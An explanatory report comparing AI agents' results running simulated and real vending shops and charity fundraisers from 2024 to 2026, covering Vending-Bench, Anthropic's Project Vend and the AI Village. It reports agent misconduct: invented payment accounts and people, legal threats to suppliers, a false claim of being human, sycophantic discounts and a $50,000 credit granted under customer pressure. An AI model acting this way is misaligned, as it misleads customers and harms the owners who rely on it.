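# How AI agents' results in running shops and raising money changed from 2024 to 2026

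## The experiments, their measures, and what can change between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, picks one action after another in pursuit of a goal. Since early 2025, several groups have had such agents run a small business or raise money for charity, and have published how much money came in. Each step is easy, such as finding a supplier, setting a price or noticing that the crisps have run out, but it is hard to keep doing this sensibly for weeks. The same groups repeated some of their tests as newer models appeared, so earlier and later results can be compared.

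Most of these results come from three kinds of test. One is a simulated vending business, in which the agent runs a vending machine that exists only in software. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, built Vending-Bench and later a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. The company's founders, Backlund and Petersson, give two reasons for the test in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Models that do well on short tasks often lose track of what they are doing over long ones, and the ability to acquire capital, which is useful to any business, also features in many hypothetical cases of AI doing harm. Other researchers have since simulated online stores and a supermarket, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which is itself a vending simulation.

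In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put Claude in charge of a small, real shop that sold snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a model's economic usefulness depends on how long it can work without a person stepping in, and the company wanted to see how the simulated work carried over to the physical world.

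The public fundraiser takes place on the open internet. AI Digest, a charity that tries to help people understand AI, runs the AI Village, where several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue a common goal. Their first goal was to raise money for charity. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith says the project aims to explore what agents can do, what they tend to do and how they treat one another in a wide range of real settings.

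### What an agent consists of

A model is a trained language model, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. If someone asks it what a shop should charge for a can of cola, it can give a sensible answer, but it cannot change the price on the shelf without a tool, which is an action that the surrounding software performs at the model's request. As Binksmith describes the process, the model receives a prompt that describes its situation and lists the available tools, then replies in a fixed format that names the tool to use. The server carries out the instruction and returns a new prompt showing what happened, and the cycle repeats. A model in such a loop is an agent. An agent running a drinks shop might check the stock list in one turn, email a wholesaler for forty cans in the next, and then ask to wait until morning.

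Scaffolding means everything around the model: the written instructions, the tools, the agent's notes, the procedures it has to follow, and any helper agents. Vending-Bench has a helper agent that stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. Scaffolding also includes details that are easy to overlook, such as the stock message that Vending-Bench sends when an agent replies without using a tool, telling it to continue its mission. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Autonomous Organizations*, Petersson acknowledged that this repetitive message might be one reason some agents fail.

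A model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. A shop's history soon outgrows the window, which is why Anthropic gave its shopkeeper tools for keeping notes. Testers can also set a lower limit. In most Vending-Bench experiments, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although the models' context windows ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens. An agent that learned from an early email which supplier was cheapest would no longer see that email some simulated weeks later. It would need to have made a note and remember to check it.

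One way around the limit is compaction, which condenses the history into a summary the agent can continue from. About every forty actions, agents in the AI Village write down what they want to remember, then begin a new session with those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to condense them. Details get lost in the process. A shopkeeping agent's summary of the month might record that cola sells best but omit the refund it promised a customer on the twelfth. Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. In May 2026 AI Digest (2026) made "Improve your memory!" the agents' goal and told them in the same message that they could not change their scaffolding.

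Many models also have a setting, called reasoning effort, for how much they think before they act. At a low setting, a model might grant a customer's request for a discount straight away, while at a high setting it might first work out what the item cost the shop. Comparing two results for the same model therefore shows little unless both used the same setting. Thinking longer also uses more tokens. Backlund described Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as thinking for a long time about each action and using a lot of tokens.

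A run is one complete attempt at a test. In Vending-Bench, a run stopped after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay its daily fee for ten days in a row. Andon Labs ran each model five times because one lucky or unlucky bulk order can decide the result of a run.

### What each figure counts

The tests report results in different units, and a shop can show a profit in one and a loss in another. Suppose the drinks shop opens with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location, as in Vending-Bench. Over twenty days the agent buys drinks for $300, sells two thirds of them for $300, and pays $40 in fees. The shop now has $460 in cash, $40 less than it started with, but also has unsold drinks that cost $100, which bring its total to $560.

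Vending-Bench scores net worth, which is the sum of cash in hand, cash still inside the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. That comes to $560, a gain of $60. Counting stock keeps an agent from looking poor just after a delivery, but it also gives full credit for goods that may never sell. An agent that spent its whole balance on a drink nobody wanted would show no loss except the daily fee. Backlund and Petersson therefore also tracked the cash balance and the number of units sold. They left out the cost of running the model. Because a run ended after a set number of messages, not on a set date in the simulation, an agent that did little each day got more days in which to sell. In the interview, Petersson accepted that earnings per day might be the more interesting signal, since nobody had told the agents about the limit.

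Vending-Bench 2 has a fixed length of one simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, its headline score is the agent's final balance, the money it holds at the end of that year. By this measure, the drinks shop finishes with $460, down $40. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a good agent has to run down its stock as the year ends. The score also doesn't reflect how the agent made its money. Some simulated customers demand refunds, and, other things equal, an agent that refuses a justified claim finishes with more money than one that pays it.

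Published scores for both simulations are averages over five runs, which can hide one disastrous run among four good ones. Andon Labs ranked models by their average in the original paper but later sorted its public table by each model's worst run, because Petersson thought that was a better indicator of how often a model fails badly.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) charts the real shop's weekly profit margin, the share of takings left after costs. The example shop bought its drinks for $200 and sold them for $300, a margin of 33 per cent, or 20 per cent after fees. Margin therefore depends on which costs the operator counts, and in a shop the size of a fridge, the labour of the people who carry the boxes could easily cost more than everything else. Margin also doesn't reflect sales volume, since selling one can gives the same margin as selling a thousand at the same price. Anthropic's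 chart pools all the shop's locations, so a good week in one city can hide a bad one in another.

Total sales, $300 in the example, is the figure that makes an agent look best. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on seven machines the company had placed in the offices of AI firms and related companies, gives a sales total and notes in brackets that this does not mean profits. An agent can raise sales by selling below cost, and a running total grows with every new machine and every month.

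Dollars donated is a simple measure of a fundraiser, which has no stock and few direct costs, but the total depends heavily on who is watching. A gift from a viewer who enjoys the spectacle counts the same as one from a stranger who found the appeal convincing. The total also depends on how many agents worked and for how long, which can be corrected for by dividing it by agent-hours (one agent-hour is one agent working for one hour). AI Digest lists the agent-hours spent on a goal. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the first fundraiser had four agents working about two hours a day for 30 days, or roughly 240 agent-hours. By 2026, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village had 27 agents and ran for eight hours a day, or 216 agent-hours in a single day. Dollars per agent-hour allows for this growth only if donations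 should rise in step with the agents' working time, which is doubtful because 27 agents in one project appeal to much the same public as four.

*AutoVend* argues more generally that the final outcome of such a test shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some newer simulations therefore also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Four sources of change

A better model is the most obvious explanation when an agent's shop loses money in spring and earns some in autumn. Anthropic replaced the model in its shop twice, first from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5. AI Digest swapped models in the middle of its first fundraiser. Of the four that began it, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed for all 30 days, so the total came from a changing group of models.

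Scaffolding tends to change at the same time as the model. While Anthropic was upgrading the model, it also rewrote the shopkeeper's instructions, gave the shopkeeper software for keeping track of customers, let it browse supplier websites and showed the purchase price of every item in the stock list. Anthropic also added a second agent as manager and made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

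Experiments can also differ in human help, meaning the work, advice, approvals and rescues that people supply while the agent runs. Andon Labs' staff restock the real machines, place orders on request and review outgoing emails, and they have stepped in regularly when an agent's decisions went wrong. In the AI Village, staff send perhaps one to four steering messages a week, and an agent needs their approval before it contacts a stranger. Between April and August 2025, any viewer could also write in the group chat. Some viewers got stuck agents moving again, while others sent them on errands or trolled them, so it is unclear whether the viewers' involvement improved or worsened the result.

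Finally, results can change with an experiment's customers, rivals and novelty. Staff at AI companies are unusual customers. Andon Labs found that people at each of its sites usually tried to fool the agents several times a day. Anthropic later reported that its staff had begun to tire of pressing the shopkeeper for deals, though partly because they had moved on to other tricks. A shop can improve for this reason even if the shopkeeper stays the same. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines, so each one's takings depend on what the others charge. Novelty matters most for the fundraisers. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* compares two fundraisers held a year apart, and its explanations for the difference include the closing of the chat to viewers and the fading novelty of a fundraiser run by AI. These two effects are hard to separate. Viewers were the agents'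 helpers and main donors, so closing the chat may have deprived the agents of both advice and money.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To find out what a new model contributes, a tester would change only the model and keep the scaffolding, the human help and the surroundings the same. The tester would run the old and new models several times each to see how much of the difference is luck. To find out what a new tool contributes, the tester would change only the tool.

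Vending-Bench is a simulation in which every run starts by default with the same balance, daily fee and demand rules, and no human helper takes part. This let Backlund and Petersson vary one condition at a time. They gave GPT-4o mini a history limit of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens and kept everything else the same. In separate trials they changed its starting balance and its daily fee. They compared those trials by units sold, because starting with $2,500 instead of $500 raises an agent's net worth regardless of how well it sells.

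Identical scaffolding is a good but incomplete control, because it may suit one model better than another. Andon Labs used a single light scaffold that it did not tune to any model. AI Digest found that Gemini agents needed extra reminders about how to click on things, and that DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, had to work by text commands alone. The simulated world also depends on a language model. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o sets each product's normal price and how sensitive buyers are to price changes, and it writes the suppliers' emails with the help of a live web search. Agents in runs some months apart may therefore deal with slightly different suppliers. A new version of the test makes a larger difference. Vending-Bench 2 has harder suppliers, a different length and a different score, so its dollar figures are not comparable with those of the original.

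Nobody can rerun a real shop from the spring of 2025 with customers who have not yet learned its weaknesses. Anthropic also kept changing its shop's set-up throughout, and notes that there was therefore no clean break between phases. The nearest thing to a controlled test is to run two versions side by side. Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the set-ups from both phases. AI Digest ran two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in the Village over the same four months, one in the usual scaffolding and one in a version based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It judged them by general impression, not by a score.

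Experiments in real shops are still worth running because a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of. In the original Vending-Bench, a formula simulated the customers, who could buy less when prices rose but could not plead for a discount or make up a story. Backlund said that after running real machines, he and Petersson wanted the simulation to include conversations with customers too.

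## The first simulated vending business, 2025

Andon Labs published Vending-Bench in February 2025 and added newly released models to its public table until 18 November 2025, when it replaced the test with the harder Vending-Bench 2. Every model ran in the same scaffolding, so the table roughly shows what better models alone achieved over those nine months.

### A simulated day

The agent starts with $500 and a machine of twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. It has no stock or suppliers. It usually starts by searching the web for popular vending products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. Replies arrive the next day, but only from wholesalers whose email addresses exist in the real world. To order, the agent has to email the product names and quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge.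 The goods reach its storage a few days later. The agent then has to tell its helper agent to load the machine and set prices, and later to collect the cash.

Each action moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. The agent can also wait for the next day. The program calculates sales once a day, and each morning the agent learns what customers bought and whether it has new email.

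Sales depend on the normal price and the price sensitivity (elasticity) that GPT-4o sets for each product, and on its estimate of daily sales at the normal price (base sales). In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson described the calculation as a simple linear one, which in outline is:

units sold = base sales × (1 + elasticity × percentage difference from the normal price)

Suppose cola costs the agent $1 a can, normally sells for $2, and has base sales of eight cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2, the agent makes a daily profit of $8. At $1.50, a quarter below the normal price, sales rise by 37.5 per cent to eleven cans, but profit falls to $5.50. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. A good range raises sales, but too many options can cut them by up to half. Finally, the program adds random noise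 and limits sales to the stock in the machine.

Because runs were limited by number of messages, they covered different numbers of days, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached day 222. An agent that did nothing lost only the $2 daily fee, so its starting money would have lasted 250 days. Many failed runs therefore ended with a few hundred dollars in the bank, which can make them look like modest businesses rather than ones that never opened.

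### The models of 2024 and early 2025

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models and one person. The table gives average results, except for the column that shows each model's worst run.

| Model | Net worth | Worst run | Units sold | Days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (still selling at the end) |
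| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 |

Every model had at least one run that finished below the $500 it started with. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst run are identical, which suggests that its row is based on a single run. Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 because of one good run, since the other four failed within days without selling anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in three of its five runs. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three good ones averaged about $3,370, far above the published average. o3-mini made money in four of its five runs, but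 gained much less.

GPT-4o mini made the mistake in the cola example. It sold more items than the person did but charged too little, and finished $262 behind.

Much of the leading models' net worth was unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. It was a Sonnet run, but not the one with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of loading what it already had in storage. Otherwise it managed that run well, tracking each product's stock and daily sales, noticing that weekends were busier, and keeping to the same routine throughout. o3-mini was less steady and spent long stretches only waiting for the next day. All the stronger models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days.

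### How runs collapsed

Most collapses began when an agent misunderstood a delivery date and tried to restock too early. The supplier's confirmation email gave an expected arrival date, but the goods could arrive late that day. When the agent told its helper to restock in the morning, the helper reported an error. A person could have waited for the arrival email or checked again in the afternoon, but the agents often treated the error as a crisis and tried to solve the wrong problem.

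In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook a rule about unpaid fees for one that would end the business after ten days without a sale. It looked for a support team that did not exist, then announced that the business was closing. The simulation had no way to close a business, so the $2 daily fee continued. Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime and answered each automatic reminder to continue by writing that there was no business left to run.

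At one point in that run, Sonnet reported having $476 left, which matches its worst published result. It had therefore lost only $24 despite a complete breakdown, and it is tied for the highest worst-run result in the table. This is a weakness of ranking models by their worst run, because an agent that stops acting early in the simulation loses very little money.

After a similar delivery error, o3-mini began writing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of using the required format, so it could do nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and decided that a supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier daily with legal threats, shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second and demanded more than $30,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro declared itself nearly broke when it still had about half its opening balance. A few runs recovered. Gemini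 2.0 Flash gave up and did nothing useful for about 800 messages, then noticed the date on an old email, realised that its goods had arrived and started selling again.

The design of the test probably made some of these collapses worse. It gave agents no way to close the business, and the reminder message kept prompting an agent that had already decided it was finished. When Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked about the scaffolding, Petersson replied that a model confused by such things is far from superintelligence, and that the test was meant to find this out. That is a fair defence if the aim is to compare models, but it leaves open how much better the same models might have done with software that, for example, clearly showed when a delivery was still on its way.

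Backlund and Petersson's trials with GPT-4o mini suggest that more money would not have solved the problem. When the agent started with $100 instead of $500, it sold far fewer items, because the daily fee left it less time to place a first order. With $2,500 it sold only slightly more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the fee was $5 a day, no run reached day 100. Removing the fee did not raise sales, because the agent tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day.

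### Whether a full context window was the cause

Language models often do worse as their input grows longer, but the agents' collapses were only weakly related to when their memory filled up. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model reached the 30,000-token limit on its history with the day it stopped selling, both averaged over its runs. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its memory on day 51 and kept selling until day 102, while o3-mini filled its memory on day 52 and kept selling until day 86. The input stopped growing once it reached the limit, so growing input could not explain a collapse 50 days later. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory was full.

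That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Across the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that does not show that full memory caused the collapses, because both dates are counted in simulated days, and a model that does little each day will reach both later. The individual dates are more informative, and they show that agents could collapse well before their memory filled and could keep trading for weeks after it did.

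Memory could also matter in a second way, because an agent can forget what has dropped out of a full context window. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the window filled, which is consistent with forgetting as a contributing cause. The main evidence against this is the trial of three history limits on GPT-4o mini, in which agents with more memory did worse. If forgetting caused the collapses, more memory should have helped. The trial covered only one fairly weak model, with five runs at each setting, so it cannot settle the matter for stronger ones. *EcoGym* (2026), a later benchmark with its own vending business, tests context length and memory modules separately.

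The agents also had note-taking tools, which could have made up for a short memory, but they used them poorly. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never looked one up. The person who attempted the task wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

In 2026, on Latent Space's *Reality*, Backlund gave a different main lesson from the first test. He recalled that very full context windows crashed the models, at a time when AI companies were not yet training for long ones. The memory trial partly supports his account, but the dates do not. The simplest reading of the evidence is that misjudged deliveries set off most of the collapses and that a longer history did not help the agents recover.

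### The table when the test ended

Later models, run in the same way, did much better. These five entries from Andon Labs' final table are in order of release, with each model's worst run also given as a share of its average.

| Model | Released | Average net worth | Worst run | Worst run as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | $2,218 | $476 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $2,077 | $1,250 | 60% |
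| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $4,694 | $3,333 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $3,579 | $2,690 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $4,388 | $3,770 | 86% |

Some newer models averaged less than older ones. Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, averaged $141 less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 averaged over $1,100 less than Grok 4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, averaged even less, at $968, and its worst run ended at $444. But Petersson considered it steadier than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because none of its runs failed as dramatically as the one that ended with emails to the FBI.

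Models' worst runs improved more consistently than their averages. The worst-run results also fell between Grok 4 and GPT-5, but as a share of the average they rose with every model in the table. By the summer of 2025, four models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) had made money in all five of their runs, which no model had done in February.

Much of the rise in the averages came from models no longer having runs that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three good runs averaged about $3,370, close to GPT-5's average across all its runs. If Sonnet had always done that well, it would have closed more than half of the gap to Gemini 3 Pro. Three runs are a small sample, but they suggest that a model from 2024 could already run the simulated machine nearly as profitably as one from late 2025, but not consistently.

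Grok 4's high average was partly due to the stopping rule. Runs ended after 2,000 messages, and Grok 4 took few actions per day, so its runs covered more days, perhaps three times as many in its best runs according to Petersson, and it sold more in total. Backlund said that Grok 4 also earned more per day than other models early on, but that its net worth then levelled off and slipped, and that the best models were closer together than they looked in the table. When xAI presented the result at Grok 4's launch, R&D World reported it as double the net worth of rivals, along with Elon Musk's joke that a million vending machines would bring in $4.7 billion a year. The score was not a year's income, because it included the $500 that each agent started with and any unsold stock, and runs had no fixed length in days.

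Luck can still shift a five-run average by hundreds of dollars, and the worst of five runs is an even noisier measure. The rise in the worst run from $476 to $3,770 is too large to attribute to luck. The ranking of Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is much less certain.

Backlund and Petersson had written that the test would be saturated, or unable to distinguish between models, once models consistently exploited its rules and varied little from run to run. The best models were approaching that point by November 2025, but on Latent Space the founders denied that saturation was the reason for a new version. They said the first test no longer resembled the way people built agents. It dropped the oldest text from the history as new text came in, and it did not use prompt caching, which lowers the price of text an AI provider has already processed. Without caching, runs of around 25 million tokens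 were expensive.

The simulated profits were also a poor guide to how the same kind of agent would do with real customers. In August 2025, a month after Grok 4's result, Andon Labs reported that none of the agents running its real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

### Why the human score is a weak yardstick

The human figure of $844 comes from one attempt by one person, who had no prior knowledge of the task and used the same tools as the agents through a chat window. They got through 67 simulated days in five hours, and the machine was still selling when the attempt ended. They negotiated with suppliers, tried a wide range of products and searched for sales statistics, but unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did not discover that sales rose on certain days.

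The person made only one attempt, which shows nothing about how much people's results vary. It also distorts the ranking by worst run, because that one score counts as the person's worst, while each model's worst is the lowest of five. In the summer of 2025 this put the human third on the table, ahead of models with much higher averages. Backlund and Petersson expected people to vary much less than models, and the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody tested them.

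The person's $844 also makes the models look more superhuman than they were, because the person had little simulated time to sell and could not apply what they learned to a second attempt. Excluding the starting $500, Grok 4 gained $4,194 and the person $344. If Grok 4 ran for five times as many days, as Labenz roughly guessed, it gained about 2.4 times as much per day as the person. Labenz suggested that their daily earnings were about equal, but he counted the starting $500 as earnings.

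An experienced operator might have done far better than $844. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimated what a good strategy could earn instead of testing a beginner. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* puts that estimate at roughly $63,000 for a simulated year. The two simulations have different rules, so the estimate cannot be converted into a score for the first one.

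## The first shop run by Claude, spring and summer 2025

In March 2025, a month after publishing Vending-Bench, Andon Labs put a similar agent in charge of real stock. The founders feared that people would vandalise a machine in a public place, so they pitched the idea to Anthropic, for which they were already testing models. Anthropic gave them space in its San Francisco office. On Latent Space, Backlund recalled that they reused almost all of the simulation's code and replaced only the simulated parts, such as the sales. Petersson said the work took about three days. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

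### What the agent had to work with

Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and identified its model at the time as Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Petersson later remembered it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also set limits of about ten items per slot and about thirty of each product in storage. Anthropic told Claudius that it could go beyond the usual office snacks and drinks.

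Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging system. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent. They also came to the office to restock the shop, and Claudius's instructions listed an hourly fee for their physical work but no charge for questions.

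Because people handled the goods, supply was probably easier than in Vending-Bench, where misjudged deliveries set off most of the collapses. None of the faults Anthropic listed concerns a late delivery. The customers were much harder to deal with. Backlund and Petersson had expected Claudius to compare sales figures, reorder what sold and try new snacks, and had not designed the shop to take orders. Anthropic's employees placed orders on Slack anyway. Petersson said he had wanted an entrepreneur that might stock an item once five other people had asked for it. Claudius instead behaved like an assistant and got people what they asked for.

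### Five weeks of trading

Claudius started with $1,000, twice the opening balance in the simulation, and finished with just under $800, according to TIME, which received the results from Anthropic before they were published. Anthropic's own account includes a chart of the shop's net worth, which covers 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The blog AI Weirdness describes the chart as showing a steady fall from $1,000 to $850, a slow recovery to $900 and then a sharp drop to $750. Those figures were read off the chart by eye, which may be why the last one is lower than TIME's.

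Anthropic blames the steepest drop on Claudius buying a large number of metal cubes and then pricing them below what it had paid. The Decoder's caption instead puts the purchase before the recovery, but Anthropic ran the shop and is the better source. Buying stock would not by itself lower net worth as Vending-Bench counts it, so Anthropic either valued the cubes at their selling price or recorded the drop as Claudius sold them.

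If the drop was about $150, the cubes account for most of the month's loss, and without them the shop would have finished near $900, still a tenth below where it started. Nobody repeated the five-week run, so it is unclear how much better or worse Claudius would have done with other customers or without the joke that started the cube craze.

### How the shop lost money

One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold. Others joined in, and Claudius ordered around 40 cubes, most of which it sold at a loss. It had quoted customers prices on Slack without first finding out what the cubes would cost, and nothing in its software made it check. Anthropic pointed out that the cubes could have been high-margin items, since the buyers were eager and no other shop in the building sold tungsten.

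Claudius also gave discounts to people who asked for them. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that appeals to fairness often succeeded, such as a customer's complaint that a colleague had a discount code and they did not. This made discounts hard to contain, because each code gave other customers a reason to ask for one. Many customers also used the codes to lower prices Claudius had already quoted, and Claudius gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

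Claudius had a standing offer of 25 per cent off for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. The discount meant a loss on anything marked up by less than a third. For example, a drink that the shop bought for $3 and priced at $3.75 would sell for $2.81. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point, and after more discussion it announced that it would get rid of discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, although it had a tool for writing such decisions down.

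Claudius also passed up chances to make money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting could have earned the shop up to $85, about two fifths of what it lost. Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

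Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up. An invented detail that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Andon Labs later said its agents sometimes gave customers false information because the correct detail no longer fit in the context window or because they failed to check it with a tool. Either could explain the Venmo account, but Anthropic did not give a cause or say how many payments went to the wrong account.

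Claudius was better at finding goods than at pricing them. When asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also set up an advance-order service for unusual items after an employee suggested the idea. The selection was still patchy, though. Futurism recounts that Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker found Japanese cider and a mouldering bag of potatoes in the fridge when he visited.

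Claudius also turned down orders for illegal or harmful things, including methamphetamine, even when staff asked playfully. AI companies train their models to refuse requests of this kind, unlike requests for a cheaper tungsten cube.

### The identity episode

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon.

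The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which the security team explained that someone had altered it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. It gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop.

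Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. The set-up may have contributed, because it misled Claudius in places. For example, its instructions described email, but it found out that it was communicating through Slack. The episode resembles the breakdowns in Vending-Bench, in which an agent formed a false belief and then interpreted everything that followed to fit it. But Claudius recovered in about a day by adopting a second false belief, and a person in a shop can challenge an agent in a way that the simulation's automatic reminder could not. Anthropic reported no sales lost to the episode. It was concerned that such behaviour could distress customers and colleagues, and that many businesses could fail in the same way at once if their agents ran on similar models.

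### What Anthropic expected to fix the shop

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that many of the mistakes were "very likely" due to missing scaffolding. It proposed better search tools and customer-tracking software, and described learning and memory as substantial difficulties in the first version. Improvements in the models' general intelligence and handling of long histories might bring faster progress. Anthropic therefore thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

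Anthropic speculated that Claude gave the discounts because its training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to customers' requests. But its short-term remedy was more scaffolding, meaning stronger instructions and regular prompts to reflect on how the business was doing. In the longer run, developers might train a model for business by rewarding sound decisions and penalising bad ones, such as selling metal at a loss. Because Anthropic could not explain the identity episode, it offered no remedy specific to it.

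This amounts to a prediction that a similar agent with better tools and firmer instructions would stop losing money. AI Weirdness takes the opposite view of the agent's gullibility, arguing that a language model is in effect improvising and follows its instructions only while that is the most likely continuation of the text, so a determined customer can always get it to abandon them. The two views disagree about whether instructions can hold up under pressure. They also differ more than they seem to about what would count as success, because a shop could profit from ordinary customers and still give a PlayStation to a clever one. Anthropic later tested the prediction by running the shop with new models, tools and helper agents, and found that the eagerness to please remained.

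### Seven machines by August

By the end of August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had served more than 500 people and taken in more than $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine and $28 a customer. The company had used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, also from OpenAI. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with help from Andon Labs' staff. Andon Labs said this was because they struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money, though they used their tools well and could manage small tasks.

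The failure was therefore not limited to Claude Sonnet 3.7 or to one office. The report does not give each model's profit or loss, so readers cannot tell whether any of the six came closer to breaking even.

### Selling $50,000 of credit for $1,000

Andon Labs' most detailed case involves Claude Sonnet 4, which came out after the first shop's trial had ended. The agent launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. A customer who wanted nothing in stock asked whether he could buy credit to use later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

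A second customer, Ben, asked for a thousand of the $50 credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. Ben told it to do the math correctly. The agent then multiplied $50 by 1,000, agreed that he should have $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and called it an incredible investment in the business.

Moments later the agent let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, which left $49,000. It then deducted $13 for his other Happy Hour orders and confirmed that he had $48,987 to spend, though he had not paid any money.

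Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, but that is how much the shop owed Ben in goods. The shop would have lost cash only as he spent the credit, and would have lost less if the goods cost it less than their prices. It could not have honoured the full credit, which was worth more than three times what all seven machines had ever sold.

The agent made worse deals too, such as agreeing to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup, for $1. After someone questioned whether the shop could afford the Happy Hour, the agent urgently messaged Andon Labs, estimating that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against $40 of revenue. It still described Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, even though it had let him pay in credit. It asked for guidance and ended up cancelling the Happy Hour orders, so most of these losses never happened.

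Like Claudius with the tungsten cubes, the agent set prices without considering what the goods would cost, and gave way when a customer pushed. Its second calculation was correct but produced the worse deal, so the mistake was not in the arithmetic. Andon Labs noticed something else that may have contributed. A customer had asked the agent to include a trust score and a business score for each person in every message, and Ben had ten out of ten for both. The agent seemed more intent on raising these scores than on making a profit.

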